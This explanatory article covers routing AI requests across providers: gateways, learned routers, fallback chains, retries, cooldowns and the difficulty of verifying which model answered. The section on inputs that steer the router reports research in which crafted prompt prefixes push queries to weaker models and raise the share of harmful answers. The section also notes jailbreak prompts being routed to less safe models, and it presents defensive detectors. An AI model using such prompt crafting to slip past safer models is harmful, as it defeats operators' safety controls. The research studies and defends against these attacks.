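# Routing AI requests across providers with fallback, and proving which model answered

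## Who stands between an application and a hosted model

Most organisations that use a large language model rely on another company to run it, because the model is too big for their own machines or its maker keeps it private. Their software sends text to this company, called the provider, through an API (application programming interface) and gets text back. A provider may have made the model itself, as Anthropic made the Claude models, or it may run a model that somebody else made and published.

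Many organisations put a gateway between an application and several model providers. A gateway is software, or a service, that chooses where to send each request and relays the answer. The application then needs only one address and one key, and the gateway can try another provider when one fails. The answer comes back with a model's name attached, but the provider or the gateway wrote that name, and the application has no ordinary way to check it.

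### Why organisations use several providers

Outages are the most obvious reason to use more than one provider. A support desk that depends on a single provider goes down when that provider does. Rate limits are a more common problem. Providers cap how many requests or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a customer may send in a given time, and they reject the excess with an error, usually code 429. A second provider can handle the excess requests.

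Price matters most for models that anyone may download and serve, because several companies sell nominally the same model at different prices and speeds. *Provider Routing*, part of the manual for OpenRouter, a large commercial gateway, lists price, speed, 429 errors and failures among the measurements that decide where a request goes. Residency rules can also narrow the choice, because a law or contract may require an organisation to keep its data in a region where its preferred provider has no servers. OpenRouter offers these customers separate EU and US addresses, and processes requests sent to each entirely within that region.

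A model can also become unavailable without notice. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of partners. Three days later, the company received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for all customers but keeping its other models available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that access returned on 1 July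 and that access through the cloud companies that resell Claude would follow.

Only a different model, either an older Claude or one from another maker, could have served as a backup, because the withdrawal also covered access to Fable 5 through those cloud companies. An organisation that wants protection against withdrawal therefore has to accept in advance that another model may answer its prompts, and it then has good reason to want to know which one did.

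Nobody outside the government can say with much confidence which model might become unavailable next. The executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI disclaims any mandatory licensing requirement, but Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that licensing has emerged anyway. Besides the action against Anthropic, it points to OpenAI, which at the government's request opened GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners. Conner's (2026) follow-up that October in the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, notes that the administration had still not released its framework for such models, so it was unclear even which models the framework covers. Customers cannot plan around the rules until they are published.

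Gateways have become a sizeable business. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, which by Stripe's count routes requests across more than 400 models from more than 80 providers. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to *OpenRouter to Sell to Stripe* (2026), a notice from OpenRouter's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb. *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (Sun, Mascarenhas and Smith, 2026) reported a price above $7 billion, and Payments Dive relayed a New York Times figure of $7.5 billion from an unnamed source.

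### One request, there and back

Suppose an insurer's staff use an AI assistant to help with claims. The assistant sends a gateway a request for Claude Fable 5, and the gateway forwards it through Amazon's cloud.

The insurer's own code assembles the prompt from standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's question, and perhaps a customer's letter from the database. It adds the name of the requested model, a list of any tools the model may call, and a few settings. The insurer sees and controls everything up to this point, but has no control over the request after sending it.

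The request travels under TLS (transport layer security), the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS keeps text secret between two endpoints and lets the caller check whose server is at the other end. The insurer's TLS connection ends at the gateway, which decrypts the request and opens a second TLS connection to the next party. The insurer can therefore confirm that it is talking to its gateway, but only the gateway can confirm the next party's identity.

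*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens between the two connections. The gateway authenticates the caller, picks a provider account from a pool, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, relays the answer as it streams back and records the tokens for billing. It holds the whole exchange in plaintext throughout. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone in that position could change the instructions, call a different model or edit the answer. The same operator controls both the returned model name and the invoice. Some changes are legitimate. A gateway may convert one API's format into another's, return a stored answer to a repeated question, or fall back to a second model that the customer has approved. An insurer that runs the gateway software on its own servers has one fewer outside company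 to trust at this step.

A cloud reseller can also stand between an application and a model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, but the reseller does not always operate the service. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* distinguishes an Anthropic-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud from a Google-managed one. The route can also change how the model behaves. Claude Fable models come with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests for dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own apps and platform on 6 August 2026, with Amazon Bedrock (Amazon's service for hosted models) and the Google and Microsoft services to follow. Until those services received the update, a biology question to Fable 5 could be screened differently depending on the route,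 even though the model name was the same.

The serving system is at the end of the path. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides it into an interface and an inference runtime. The interface checks the caller's identity, enforces rate limits and content policies, and counts tokens. The runtime schedules the request, groups it with other customers' requests and runs the model. The company that operates these layers can read the request and decides nearly everything about how the model answers it. It may also pass the request to another model. For example, if a classifier blocks the insurer's question and the insurer has switched on fallback, a different Claude model replies.

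As the answer returns to the application, the model name may be written more than once. The serving system writes it first. Anthropic documents a `model` field that names the model that produced the message, even after a fallback. For Fable 5, the value is `claude-fable-5` on Anthropic's own API and `anthropic.claude-fable-5` in an example reply in the documentation of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The gateway then composes the reply that the application reads, and fills in the field itself. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* states that the field will name the model OpenRouter ultimately used, which is also the model it charges for.

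Up to three companies may have handled this string before the insurer's code reads it, and nothing in the string shows who wrote the version that arrived or, if it's wrong, where the error was introduced. Zhou and colleagues write that the customer hands over data and gets back "claims about which model was run and how many tokens were consumed".

Most gateways' claims about which model answered may well be true, but a false one would look the same. Wu and colleagues compared 20 commercial gateways (not a random sample) with the model makers' official APIs. In the first round they flagged nine gateways whose answers differed from the official ones for at least one model, but they could not tell which model had produced those answers.

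### Weights, probabilities and signatures

How a customer can check which model answered depends on whether the model's weights are public. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training, often many billions of them. Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.3 70B, which makes it an open-weight model. Any provider with the hardware can serve it, and a customer who doubts an answer can run a copy and compare. Claude Fable 5 is a closed-weight model. Anthropic keeps the weights, so an outsider can compare a doubtful answer only with output from another hosted endpoint that they have reason to trust.

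Providers can serve the same open-weight model at different numerical precisions, meaning with different numbers of bits for each weight. Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion weights, which take up roughly 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits each. Quantisation stores the weights in fewer bits. At 4 bits they fit into about 35 gigabytes, which makes the model much cheaper to serve, but the weights have to be rounded. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so if those values lie 0.125 apart, a weight of 0.7314 becomes 0.75. Billions of these small errors usually change the answers little, though OpenRouter warns that quantised models may do worse on some prompts. The gateway lets customers filter providers by precision, and the options include 4-bit to 32-bit formats and `unknown`.

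A model produces text one token at a time, using its weights to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, a model might assign 0.90 to "Canberra", 0.06 to "Sydney", and the remaining 0.04 to all other tokens combined. Some APIs return such probabilities along with the text, usually as natural logarithms (the logarithm of 0.90 is about −0.105). The probabilities reveal much more than the text does, because two models may both answer "Canberra" while one assigns it 0.90 and the other 0.55.

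The serving software then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. With the figures above, about one run in ten would continue with something other than "Canberra". A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one.

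The same model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, because computers round as they add and the order of addition affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Going from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. On a real serving system, the order can depend on how many other customers' requests share the batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two answers can then drift far apart. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model changed, and an identical answer is weak evidence that it stayed the same, because many models give the same answer to simple factual questions.

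Two tools from cryptography offer another approach to the problem. One is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file or message, produced by a fixed public recipe. With the common recipe SHA-256, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing a single letter scrambles the whole result, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The same recipe works on a 140-gigabyte file of weights, so a customer who downloads Llama can use the hash to confirm that the copy matches the published one bit for bit. A provider could quote the same hash to its customers, which would identify the file precisely but wouldn't show whether the provider had loaded that file when the request came in.

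A digital signature ties a message to whoever holds a particular secret key. The signer uses that key to compute a signature from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the message. If a gateway signs the line "request 17, model claude-fable-5" and somebody later changes the 5 to a 4, the check fails, and the gateway cannot easily deny having signed the original. The insurer can therefore be certain who made the claim, but not that the claim is true, because the signature would still verify if the gateway had called a cheaper model and signed that line anyway.

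## How a gateway picks a model and provider for each request

The insurer's request can usually take several routes from the gateway, each a combination of provider, model name, account and endpoint. The gateway first removes every route the request isn't allowed to use, then ranks the rest by preference and takes the best. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, which describes a service that picks among more than 40 models on the company's cloud, calls these steps "Filter" and "Rank".

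### Filtering out routes

Some limits are technical. A long claims file won't fit into a model with a short context window (the most text it can take in at once), and an assistant that looks up policies needs a model that can call tools. Microsoft checks a request's tools, output format and any images, but checks the remaining settings only if the customer asks. By default, OpenRouter may send a request to a provider that doesn't support all of the request's settings, and that provider ignores the ones it doesn't know. Suppose the insurer fixes the random seed, the number that starts the random choice of tokens, so that it can compare answers later. Unless it also turns on `require_parameters`, the answer may come from a provider that ignored the seed.

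Besides the regional addresses, OpenRouter lets customers name the only providers a request may use or the ones to avoid, set a maximum price, and exclude providers that may store or train on their data. It enforces these limits even if that means the request fails, for example because no provider is cheap enough. Speed settings only change the order of the list, so a provider slower than the customer's `preferred_max_latency` moves to the end.

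Filtering providers by data policy is reliable only if their policy labels are accurate. OpenRouter tags each provider with a data policy, but warns that the tags are "not a definitive source" and represent its best knowledge. Its zero-data-retention filter still admits endpoints that keep prompts solely to prevent abuse, unless the customer's account settings exclude them. An insurer with a strict retention duty would need to know about that setting.

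The list of approved models can be a filter too. A person normally writes this list, but *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) proposes software that updates it automatically. Small AI models act as judges, scoring each model's answers against criteria such as data protection, and the gateway drops any model whose score falls below a minimum. The judges are not yet good enough for this. On 49 examples that Dussert annotated, the four judge models agreed with the annotations between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points.

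### Choosing a provider for the same model

Several providers may pass the filter for an open-weight model such as Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest way to rank them is in a fixed order that the customer sets. Customers can also have OpenRouter sort providers by price, output speed or delay before the first token.

OpenRouter's more complicated default rule estimates the cost of a good response from each provider, based on recent price, speed and errors, and whether tool calls are well formed. It then picks a provider at random, favoring better ones, so two identical requests sent a second apart can go to different providers. Providers that are far behind still get a little traffic so that the gateway can detect any improvement. Later messages in a conversation stay with the same provider while its prompt cache is warm, meaning it still holds the processed form of the earlier text and can reuse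 it cheaply.

The insurer gets the model it requested, Llama 3.3 70B, whichever provider the gateway picks, but the precision and other serving settings may differ. A customer that cares about this can name an exact endpoint, such as `deepinfra/fp8`, an 8-bit endpoint at the provider DeepInfra.

One setting can make OpenRouter choose the model as well as the provider. A request can list several models, and OpenRouter normally tries the providers of the first before it considers the second. If the customer sets `partition` to `"none"`, OpenRouter ranks the endpoints of all the models together. An example in its manual lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash and sorts by speed, so the fastest endpoint answers even when Claude is first in the list and working normally.

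### Choosing a different model

A customer can also let a router choose the model by sending a name such as `openrouter/auto`, or `auto` at Microsoft. The customer is then guaranteed only a model that the router rates as suitable, not a particular one. Both services report the chosen model in the reply, and OpenRouter also lists the models it considered and the reason for its choice on request. Like any reported model name, these details are the gateway's own claims.

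LiteLLM is gateway software that organisations can run on their own servers. In a sample configuration for one of its routers, a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, rates each request as simple, medium, complex or needing reasoning. Simple requests go to Claude Haiku 4.5, medium ones to Claude Sonnet 5, and the rest to Claude Opus 5. Another LiteLLM router learns which model does best on each type of request. The administrator gives each model a quality tier and a list of strengths, and LiteLLM weighs quality against cost, for instance with a weight of 0.7 on quality.

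Rating a request is harder in the middle of a conversation, because a short message like "Now do the same for the other one" can refer to a complex task. When Lo, an engineer at LiteLLM, included three earlier turns in the classifier's input by default, its accuracy on follow-up messages rose from 14% to 78%.

A router can change how it picks models without notice to the application. Applications that sent requests to `openrouter/auto` throughout 2026 went through three different rules with no change to their own code. In June, OpenRouter's *Auto Router* described a service that relied on Not Diamond, a company that predicts which model will answer a prompt best. In August, OpenRouter's *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market* announced a replacement for all users. The new router sorted each prompt into one of about 30 task types, looked up which models OpenRouter's customers had spent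 most on for that task in the past seven days, and picked from the customer's chosen price band. By December, OpenRouter was describing a third rule: a fast decision model rates the request, and a policy weighs the rating against prices, cache status and benchmark results.

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) points out that the August version routes by popularity instead of predicted quality. Popularity is some evidence of quality, since customers who pay for a model presumably like the results. But they may also pay out of habit, or because the model suits prompts quite unlike the insurer's.

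### When the cheaper model is good enough

Most learned routers are designed to save money by using an expensive model only when it is likely to give a better answer. A router choosing between two models uses the cheaper one when that model's predicted chance of giving an adequate answer is above a threshold.

RouteLLM, a research system from 2024, made this approach popular. According to *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), RouteLLM estimated the chance that the expensive model would beat the cheap one on a given query, and used the expensive model if that chance reached a threshold the user had set. It had four ways to make this estimate. One looked up similar past queries and how people had judged the answers. Another used a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the cheap model's score from 1 to 5, and counted a 4 or 5 as good enough.

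The right threshold depends on what a bad answer costs. Suppose the expensive model costs 2 cents a request and answers adequately 96% of the time, while the cheap one costs 0.4 cents. Each inadequate answer costs the insurer 50 cents of staff time to fix. If the cheap model has a 95% chance of answering a question adequately, its expected cost is 0.4 + 0.05 × 50 = 2.9 cents, which is less than the expensive model's 2 + 0.04 × 50 = 4 cents. On a harder question, where the cheap model's chance is 80%, its expected cost rises to 10.4 cents, and the expensive model is the much better choice.

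In general, if the models cost *c* and *C*, the expensive one succeeds with probability *q*, and a bad answer costs *L*, the cheap model is the better choice when its chance of success *p* satisfies

*p* > *q* − (*C* − *c*) / *L*

With the insurer's figures, the threshold is 0.96 − 1.6/50, or 92.8%. If a bad answer costs $5 instead of 50 cents, the threshold rises to 95.7%, and the question with the 95% chance should now go to the expensive model. This assumes the router's predictions are accurate. If it predicts 95% for questions that the cheap model gets right only 80% of the time, it will lose money on them even though its predictions show a saving.

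The money a router saves can be less than the cost of fixing its extra errors. In July 2026, LiteLLM replayed 220 prompts from six public benchmarks through its router and reported a 40.4% saving at 97.1% of the quality of Claude Opus 5. The router passed 91.8% of the prompts at $10.47 per thousand requests. Opus 5 alone passed 94.5%, and the reported saving implies that it would have cost about $17.57. The router therefore saves about $7.10 per thousand requests but adds about 27 failures, so it saves about 26 cents per extra failure. A claims handler paid $30 an hour earns that in about half a minute, so the saving disappears if a bad answer takes longer than that to notice and fix. This estimate is rough because the difference in pass rates comes from only six prompts. On a larger set of 8,399 queries, the router saved 74.5% but kept only 87.3% of the quality.

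Eisele makes the same point about coding assistants in *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say*. Repeated explanations and corrections can use up the savings from a cheaper model, so Eisele wants to compare models by the cost of reaching an acceptable change. That seems the right comparison for most other work too.

### How well routers do

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods with using one good model for every request, across 21 datasets and 33 models. In the tests that took cost into account, the best single model was GPT-5. The best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, or matched its accuracy for up to 31.7% less money. Several other routers failed to match GPT-5 at any price. OpenRouter's automatic router scored 24.7% below GPT-5, although it chose from its own pool of models, which the researchers could not change. OpenRouter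 has since replaced that router.

The routers in this benchmark seem to have learned mostly crude distinctions, such as sending mathematics to one model and code to another. They did badly when the choice of model mattered. A test with 20 small models included 410 questions that at most three of the models answered correctly. On those questions, two of the leading routers picked a model that answered correctly only about 24% of the time.

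Using a powerful model as the router does not solve this. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) had eight language models assign coding tasks to one another. Claude Opus 4.6 was the worst router even though it was the strongest coder, and all eight did worse than a simple rule that always used the best model for each category of task.

Training a router on the right kind of task helps a lot more. *Switchcraft* (2026) trained a small classifier on tool-calling requests. It reached 82.7% accuracy at $0.87 per thousand queries, while GPT-4.1, the best single model, reached 83.2% at $7.36. A similar router trained mainly on chat reached only 77.5%, which is worse than a rule based on prompt length and worse than sending everything to GPT-5 nano, which scored 78.8% at $0.18. An organisation that buys a router trained on somebody else's traffic could easily end up with one that does worse than these simpler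 options.

Comparing a router with random selection at the same cost can show whether it chooses models well or just uses cheap ones often. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* compared two of the company's routers with a cost-matched control that picked models at random in the same proportions. At a saving of about 58%, the router that compares the meaning of prompts got 82 of 90 exact-match questions right, significantly better than the control. The rule-based router got 71, which was not significantly better than the control.

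Reports from vendors often lack such a baseline. OpenRouter compared its August router only with the one it replaced. On a research benchmark, the new router's default setting scored 62.9% against the old router's 43.2%, but cost $276 against $147. On a coding benchmark, both scored 30.4%, and the new one cost about a third less. Neither result shows whether a customer would do better with one fixed model, though OpenRouter now publishes scores for single models next to those of its routers. LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]* cites a 51.1% saving over 272,876 production requests. LiteLLM calculated this by pricing the same tokens at the flagship model's rates, and cautions that this is "a model, not an A/B test". The flagship might have used more or fewer tokens, and the calculation doesn't account for answer quality.

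### Routing by sensitivity

A router can also predict whether a request contains personal data and use the prediction to decide where the request may go. *ComplianceGate* (Dey, 2026) describes a system built to do this for banks and other regulated firms. Before any language model receives a query, a small classifier gives it one of six labels, which combine three levels of difficulty with the presence or absence of personal data. Queries with personal data go to local servers, and the rest may go to servers elsewhere. If the classifier's confidence in its label is below 80%, the system treats the query as difficult and containing personal data, and sends it to the largest model on local servers.

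Dey tested the design on 600 queries, against a baseline that sent all of them to one large model. Average response time fell by 39%, entirely because smaller models handled the simple and medium queries. The classifier added only about 7 milliseconds. The cost fell by 33% for an even mix of simple, medium and complex queries, and by 52% for a mix with 60% simple ones. The paper gives a formula that puts the saving for the even mix at 52%. That estimate is too high because the formula uses $0.000727, the price of a 400-token answer, for every query on the large model, when the same model answers a simple query for $0.000180.

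The design can still allow data residency violations, though Dey also claims that it eliminates them. The 80% rule only catches queries the classifier is unsure about. If an employee asks "Is Mrs Okafor's hip replacement covered?" and the classifier is 97% confident that this contains no personal data, the query passes the threshold and leaves the region. Dey concedes in a later section that a misclassified query could cause a violation, and suggests a higher threshold for organisations with zero tolerance. That would send more queries to the expensive local servers and still miss the most confident mistakes.

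The reported accuracy is high, at 99.2% with near-perfect detection of personal data, but even a small error rate means many misses at high volume. If an insurer sends a million queries a month, a tenth of them contain personal data, and the classifier catches 99.5% of those, 500 queries with personal data still get out each month.

The test was also easier than real use. The classifier reads only the first 128 tokens of a query, roughly a hundred words, so it would miss a customer's name halfway down a long pasted letter. The test queries averaged between 14 and 33 tokens, too short for this to matter. The whole test ran in a single Amazon region, so no query crossed a border.

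A legal limit on where data may go belongs in the filter. If the insurer permits only EU routes for all requests from its claims department, a classifier that chooses the wrong model still cannot send the data outside the EU. The insurer gives up the savings from cheaper servers elsewhere and must apply the same limit to its fallback routes.

### Inputs that steer the router

A learned router bases its decision on the prompt, so the prompt's wording can change that decision even when no one is attacking the router. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a benchmark in which routers trained on human preferences routed queries by category, and so sent some jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) to weaker and less safe models.

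Zhang and colleagues studied attacks that add specially crafted text before ordinary queries to change which model a router picks. They tested RouteLLM's four routers, which chose between GPT-4o and a weaker model, Mixtral 8x7B. They report an average success rate above 80%, which seems to refer to attempts to push easy queries to the expensive model and so raise somebody's bill. Attempts to push queries to the weaker model mostly worked less than 60% of the time.

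The attack worked very well on some routers, however. On a set of school mathematics problems, it diverted about 95% of the queries that one router would have sent to GPT-4o, and the system's score fell from 38 to 15. With the same router, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer rose from 43% to 73%. These are research routers from 2024, so the figures may not apply to commercial ones.

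Taking a majority vote among the four routers hardly helped, because text that worked against one often worked against the others. Zhang and colleagues then trained a detector that compares each new query with four known normal ones and blocks it if most of the comparisons look wrong. It caught nearly all the attacks in their tests and flagged less than 4% of normal queries. When they gave an attacker full knowledge of the detector and the router, about 30% of the attacks still succeeded. Filtering the list of models limits the damage from those attacks, because the router can't choose a model the customer has excluded, however the query is worded.

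## How a fallback chain reacts to a failure

Even the best-ranked route sometimes fails. The gateway then works through a fallback chain, an ordered list of routes it may try for one request, with conditions for moving to the next. The usual procedure is:

1. Classify the failure from the status code, the error message or the lack of any reply.
2. If the fault may pass quickly, wait a moment and try the same route again, with a longer wait each time.
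3. If the route keeps failing, stop sending it requests for a while. This is a cooldown.
4. Move to the next route that the request is allowed to use.
5. Return an error once the chain runs out or the request reaches a limit on attempts or time.

In an example from LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, the gateway gives each attempt 10 seconds, retries up to three times, and then switches to another model. If a deployment (one running instance of a model, with its own account and limits) fails more than three times within 30 seconds, the gateway stops using it for 30 seconds.

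### Why each failure needs its own rule

A server error, usually code 500 to 504, points to a fault at the provider. These faults are often brief, so it makes sense for the gateway to retry the same route once before it tries the next one.

A rate limit (code 429) means the provider is working but the account has used up its allowance, so an immediate retry will probably fail too. The reply may include a `Retry-After` header with the number of seconds to wait. The gateway can wait that long or immediately send the request to another provider where the insurer has a separate allowance.

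Timeouts are harder to handle, because the gateway can't tell whether the provider never received the request or is still working on it. If the gateway sends the request elsewhere, the insurer may pay for two answers.

An invalid request, such as one with a missing parameter, will fail again on the same route and probably on the others, so the gateway should return the error to the application. A prompt that is too long for the model is a partial exception. OpenRouter treats it as a final failure, but LiteLLM lets administrators set up a separate chain of models with larger context windows. If every model in that chain fails, LiteLLM returns an error without trying the general chain.

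When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers declines a request, the API returns code 200, the normal code for success, with `refusal` as the reason for stopping, so monitoring that counts error codes misses it. The same model will usually refuse again, so the retry has to go to a different one. But if a request asks Claude to reproduce its internal reasoning, Anthropic does not recommend a fallback model and advises developers to reword the request.

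A chain that checks only error codes will therefore miss some failures. The example in Traefik's *AI Gateway Failover*, a guide from a maker of gateway software, switches provider on codes 429 and 500 to 504, so a refusal goes back to the application as if it were an answer. Anthropic's server-side fallback switches models only on classifier refusals, and returns rate limit and overload errors to the caller. An insurer that wants protection against both kinds of failure needs both mechanisms. It also needs enough capacity on the fallback model, because Anthropic returns the original refusal if that model is rate limited.

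Gateways can also misread a failure. LiteLLM's manual describes a case in which the provider rejects a very long prompt for exceeding the deployment's token rate limit, but the gateway reports that the prompt was too long for the model. That error could send the request down the wrong chain. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a LiteLLM bug in which the gateway sometimes failed to subtract requests that ended in an error from its count of a key's requests in progress. The count eventually reached the limit, and the gateway then rejected every new request for that key with a 429. Waiting, the normal response to a 429, wouldn't have helped because no requests were actually in progress.

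### Retries with growing delays

Retries can turn a short outage into a long one if many clients retry at the same moment. Pandey and Singh (2026), who work for the gateway company Metriqual, ran into this in *ContinuityBench* while testing failover with 100 simultaneous conversations. When the first provider failed, all 100 conversations moved to a free tier of Google's Gemini that allowed 15 requests a minute. Those that were rejected all retried after the same fixed wait. With a two-second wait, that means up to 3,000 requests a minute. The test system eventually ran out of network connections and crashed.

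The standard remedy is exponential backoff with jitter, meaning delays that grow after each failure and include a random part. Pandey and Singh used

wait = min(30, 2^*a* + *U*) seconds

where *a* is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on, and *U* is a random number between 0 and 1. The first four waits are therefore 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 8–9 seconds. The doubling reduces the load on the provider, and the random part separates clients that failed together.

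Pandey and Singh call this remedy sufficient, but their evidence is weak. Their successful runs also dropped Gemini and used only Claude as the fallback, so it's unclear how much the delays helped. No schedule of delays could have made the original set-up succeed quickly, because 100 requests take at least six minutes at 15 requests a minute, and the system allowed only five attempts per request.

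*FailureAtlas* reports a similar retry storm among 100 AI agents after a brief 502 error. All of them retried at the same fixed interval, and 25% of the requests failed permanently. Providers may also bill for partial answers, so each wave of retries can cost money for text that the application discards.

Retries in different layers multiply. If the insurer's code retries twice and the gateway retries three times, one question can become 3 × 4 = 12 attempts on a provider that is already struggling. Letting only one layer retry is usually simpler.

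### Cooldowns and circuit breakers

A cooldown keeps all requests away from a failing deployment, whereas a retry delay holds back a single request. Many gateways implement cooldowns with a circuit breaker, which cuts off a route when its error rate gets too high. In Traefik's example, the breaker opens if more than 30% of responses are server errors or more than 10% of requests hit network errors. For the next 30 seconds it answers every request with an immediate 503, which sends the request to the next provider. It then lets traffic back gradually over 20 seconds. Traefik suggests also opening the breaker when the slowest 5% of requests take more than 10 seconds, which would catch a provider that still works but is too slow to be useful.

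The simple fallback function in LiteLLM's library tries each entry in a list once, with no cooldown or time budget. Developers who want cooldowns, or retries with growing delays, have to use LiteLLM's Router, which tracks the health of each deployment.

Cooldowns work best when customers of the same gateway share them. If one customer's request fails because a server is broken, the gateway can keep other customers from hitting the same failure. But some failures affect only the customer who caused them, and others end before the cooldown does.

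In *Cooldown Landmines*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that shared cooldowns in LiteLLM v1.99.0 let one customer's failures divert another customer's requests. This version keeps one cooldown record for each deployment, and a cooldown lasts five seconds by default. Suppose the insurer shares a gateway with a retailer, and a burst of requests from the retailer exhausts the quota of a deployment they both use. The deployment returns a 429, and LiteLLM starts a cooldown. Even if the quota resets a moment later, the gateway keeps sending the insurer's requests elsewhere until the cooldown ends. In one test with a 15-second cooldown, the deployments answered direct calls 3, 6 and 9 seconds after the burst, while the gateway was still turning away the second customer's requests.

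The researchers' fix is to record cooldowns from 429 errors separately for each customer. Server errors still start a shared cooldown, because a broken server affects every customer. They compared the two designs in five pairs of runs. In each run, the second customer sent 12 requests after the deployments had recovered. The original design diverted 54 of the 60 requests to a fallback, and the new one diverted none.

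Separate cooldowns for each customer send more traffic to quotas that really are exhausted, because each customer has to hit the limit itself. With 64 customers and a deployment that kept returning 429s, the median number of requests reaching it rose from 15 to 209. Shortening a shared cooldown is simpler. Cutting it from 12 seconds to one also restored service to the second customer in all five runs, but it let the customer that had caused the problem use the deployment again too, and it doubled the attempts in an overload test from 10 to 20.

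Separate records seem clearly better when each customer has its own quota with the provider. The choice is harder when customers share one quota, because separate records then lead to many pointless attempts during a long shortage. A 429 doesn't show whose quota ran out, so the gateway's operator has to configure this.

Gao and colleagues also found that a request could start a cooldown without reaching a provider. When LiteLLM rejected a request because the customer had exceeded its own limit, it could still count the rejection as a failure of the deployment. Marking such rejections prevented this in their tests.

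These tests used simulated providers and the researchers' own servers, so they don't show how often customers of real gateways affect each other. Both remedies are prototypes. The problem can also occur outside LiteLLM. The researchers produced the same kind of exclusion in Kong, another gateway, after switching on passive health checks, which mark a server as unhealthy when ordinary requests fail. Kong leaves these checks off by default.

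### When no permitted route is left

A cooldown can remove every route that satisfies a customer's region rule. Gao and colleagues deliberately created this situation in 20 trials. The request broke the rule all 20 times when they allowed fallback to a server in another region, and the customer got no answer all 20 times when they disabled fallback. These results follow almost directly from the set-up, but an organisation has to decide in advance which outcome it prefers.

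If its region rule is a legal duty, the insurer should accept the error. A second route inside the region would make such errors rarer, provided it doesn't share a cooldown with the first. Routes can easily be set up to share one by mistake. In a sample LiteLLM configuration published by AWS, a main route limited to 3 requests a minute and its fallback, limited to 25, had the same deployment ID, so one cooldown would have removed both.

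### Time limits

Suppose the insurer uses the LiteLLM settings from the start of this section, and its first provider stops replying. The first attempt and three retries each time out after 10 seconds, which takes 40 seconds plus the delays between them. If the second provider then answers in four seconds, the employee waits at least 44 seconds. If the insurer's application times out after 30 seconds, the employee gets an error before the gateway tries the second provider.

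Without retries after a timeout, the answer would have arrived after 14 seconds. For this reason, *Configure LLM provider fallback*, a guide from the AI platform company DataRobot, recommends a low number of retries, such as one. The example in *Provider Fallback*, from the open-source Envoy AI Gateway, makes only one attempt at each priority level but gives each attempt 30 seconds, so two unresponsive providers could take up a full minute. LiteLLM warns that such limits apply to each attempt, not to the whole request, so developers have to work out the total wait themselves.

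Cooldowns spare most employees the wait. If the insurer sends one request a second and doesn't retry, the fourth timeout comes 13 seconds into the outage and starts the cooldown. By then about 14 requests have gone to the failed provider, and each of those employees waits 10 seconds before the gateway tries the second provider. The next 30 requests go straight to the second provider.

A shorter timeout reduces the wait but cuts off good answers that arrive slowly. In the last run of *ContinuityBench*, the median response after a failover took about 4.5 seconds, but the slowest 5% took more than 17 seconds. A 10-second limit would have cut off at least that 5%. An organisation can set a sensible limit only if it knows how long its own requests normally take.

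### After the answer has started to arrive

Many applications stream an answer, showing each piece of text as the model produces it. A gateway can switch providers without the user noticing only before the first piece arrives. OpenRouter tries another provider if an attempt fails before any output has reached the application, but not after.

Suppose the employee has already read "The policy covers the water damage, provided that" when the connection breaks. A second model, starting over, might answer that the policy doesn't cover the damage. If the gateway appended the new answer to the partial one, the employee would read a text that contradicts itself. The application may also have already acted on the first part, such as by running a tool call. So the gateway should report the failure, and the application should mark the partial answer as incomplete or remove it before asking again.

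An application can't rely on the status code to detect these failures. OpenRouter sends a 200 as soon as a provider accepts the request, before the model has produced any tokens, and can't change it later. If every provider then fails, the application still receives a 200, with an error inside the response. The application should also check that the answer ended properly. Atlassian, a software company, advises developers to look for a missing `finish_reason`, the field that normally records why the model stopped.

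Another option is to give a model the unfinished text and ask it to continue. Atlassian reports that when it tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model typically either continued from the interruption or explained why the partial text had already answered the question. Such an explanation would be out of place in the middle of a letter to a customer.

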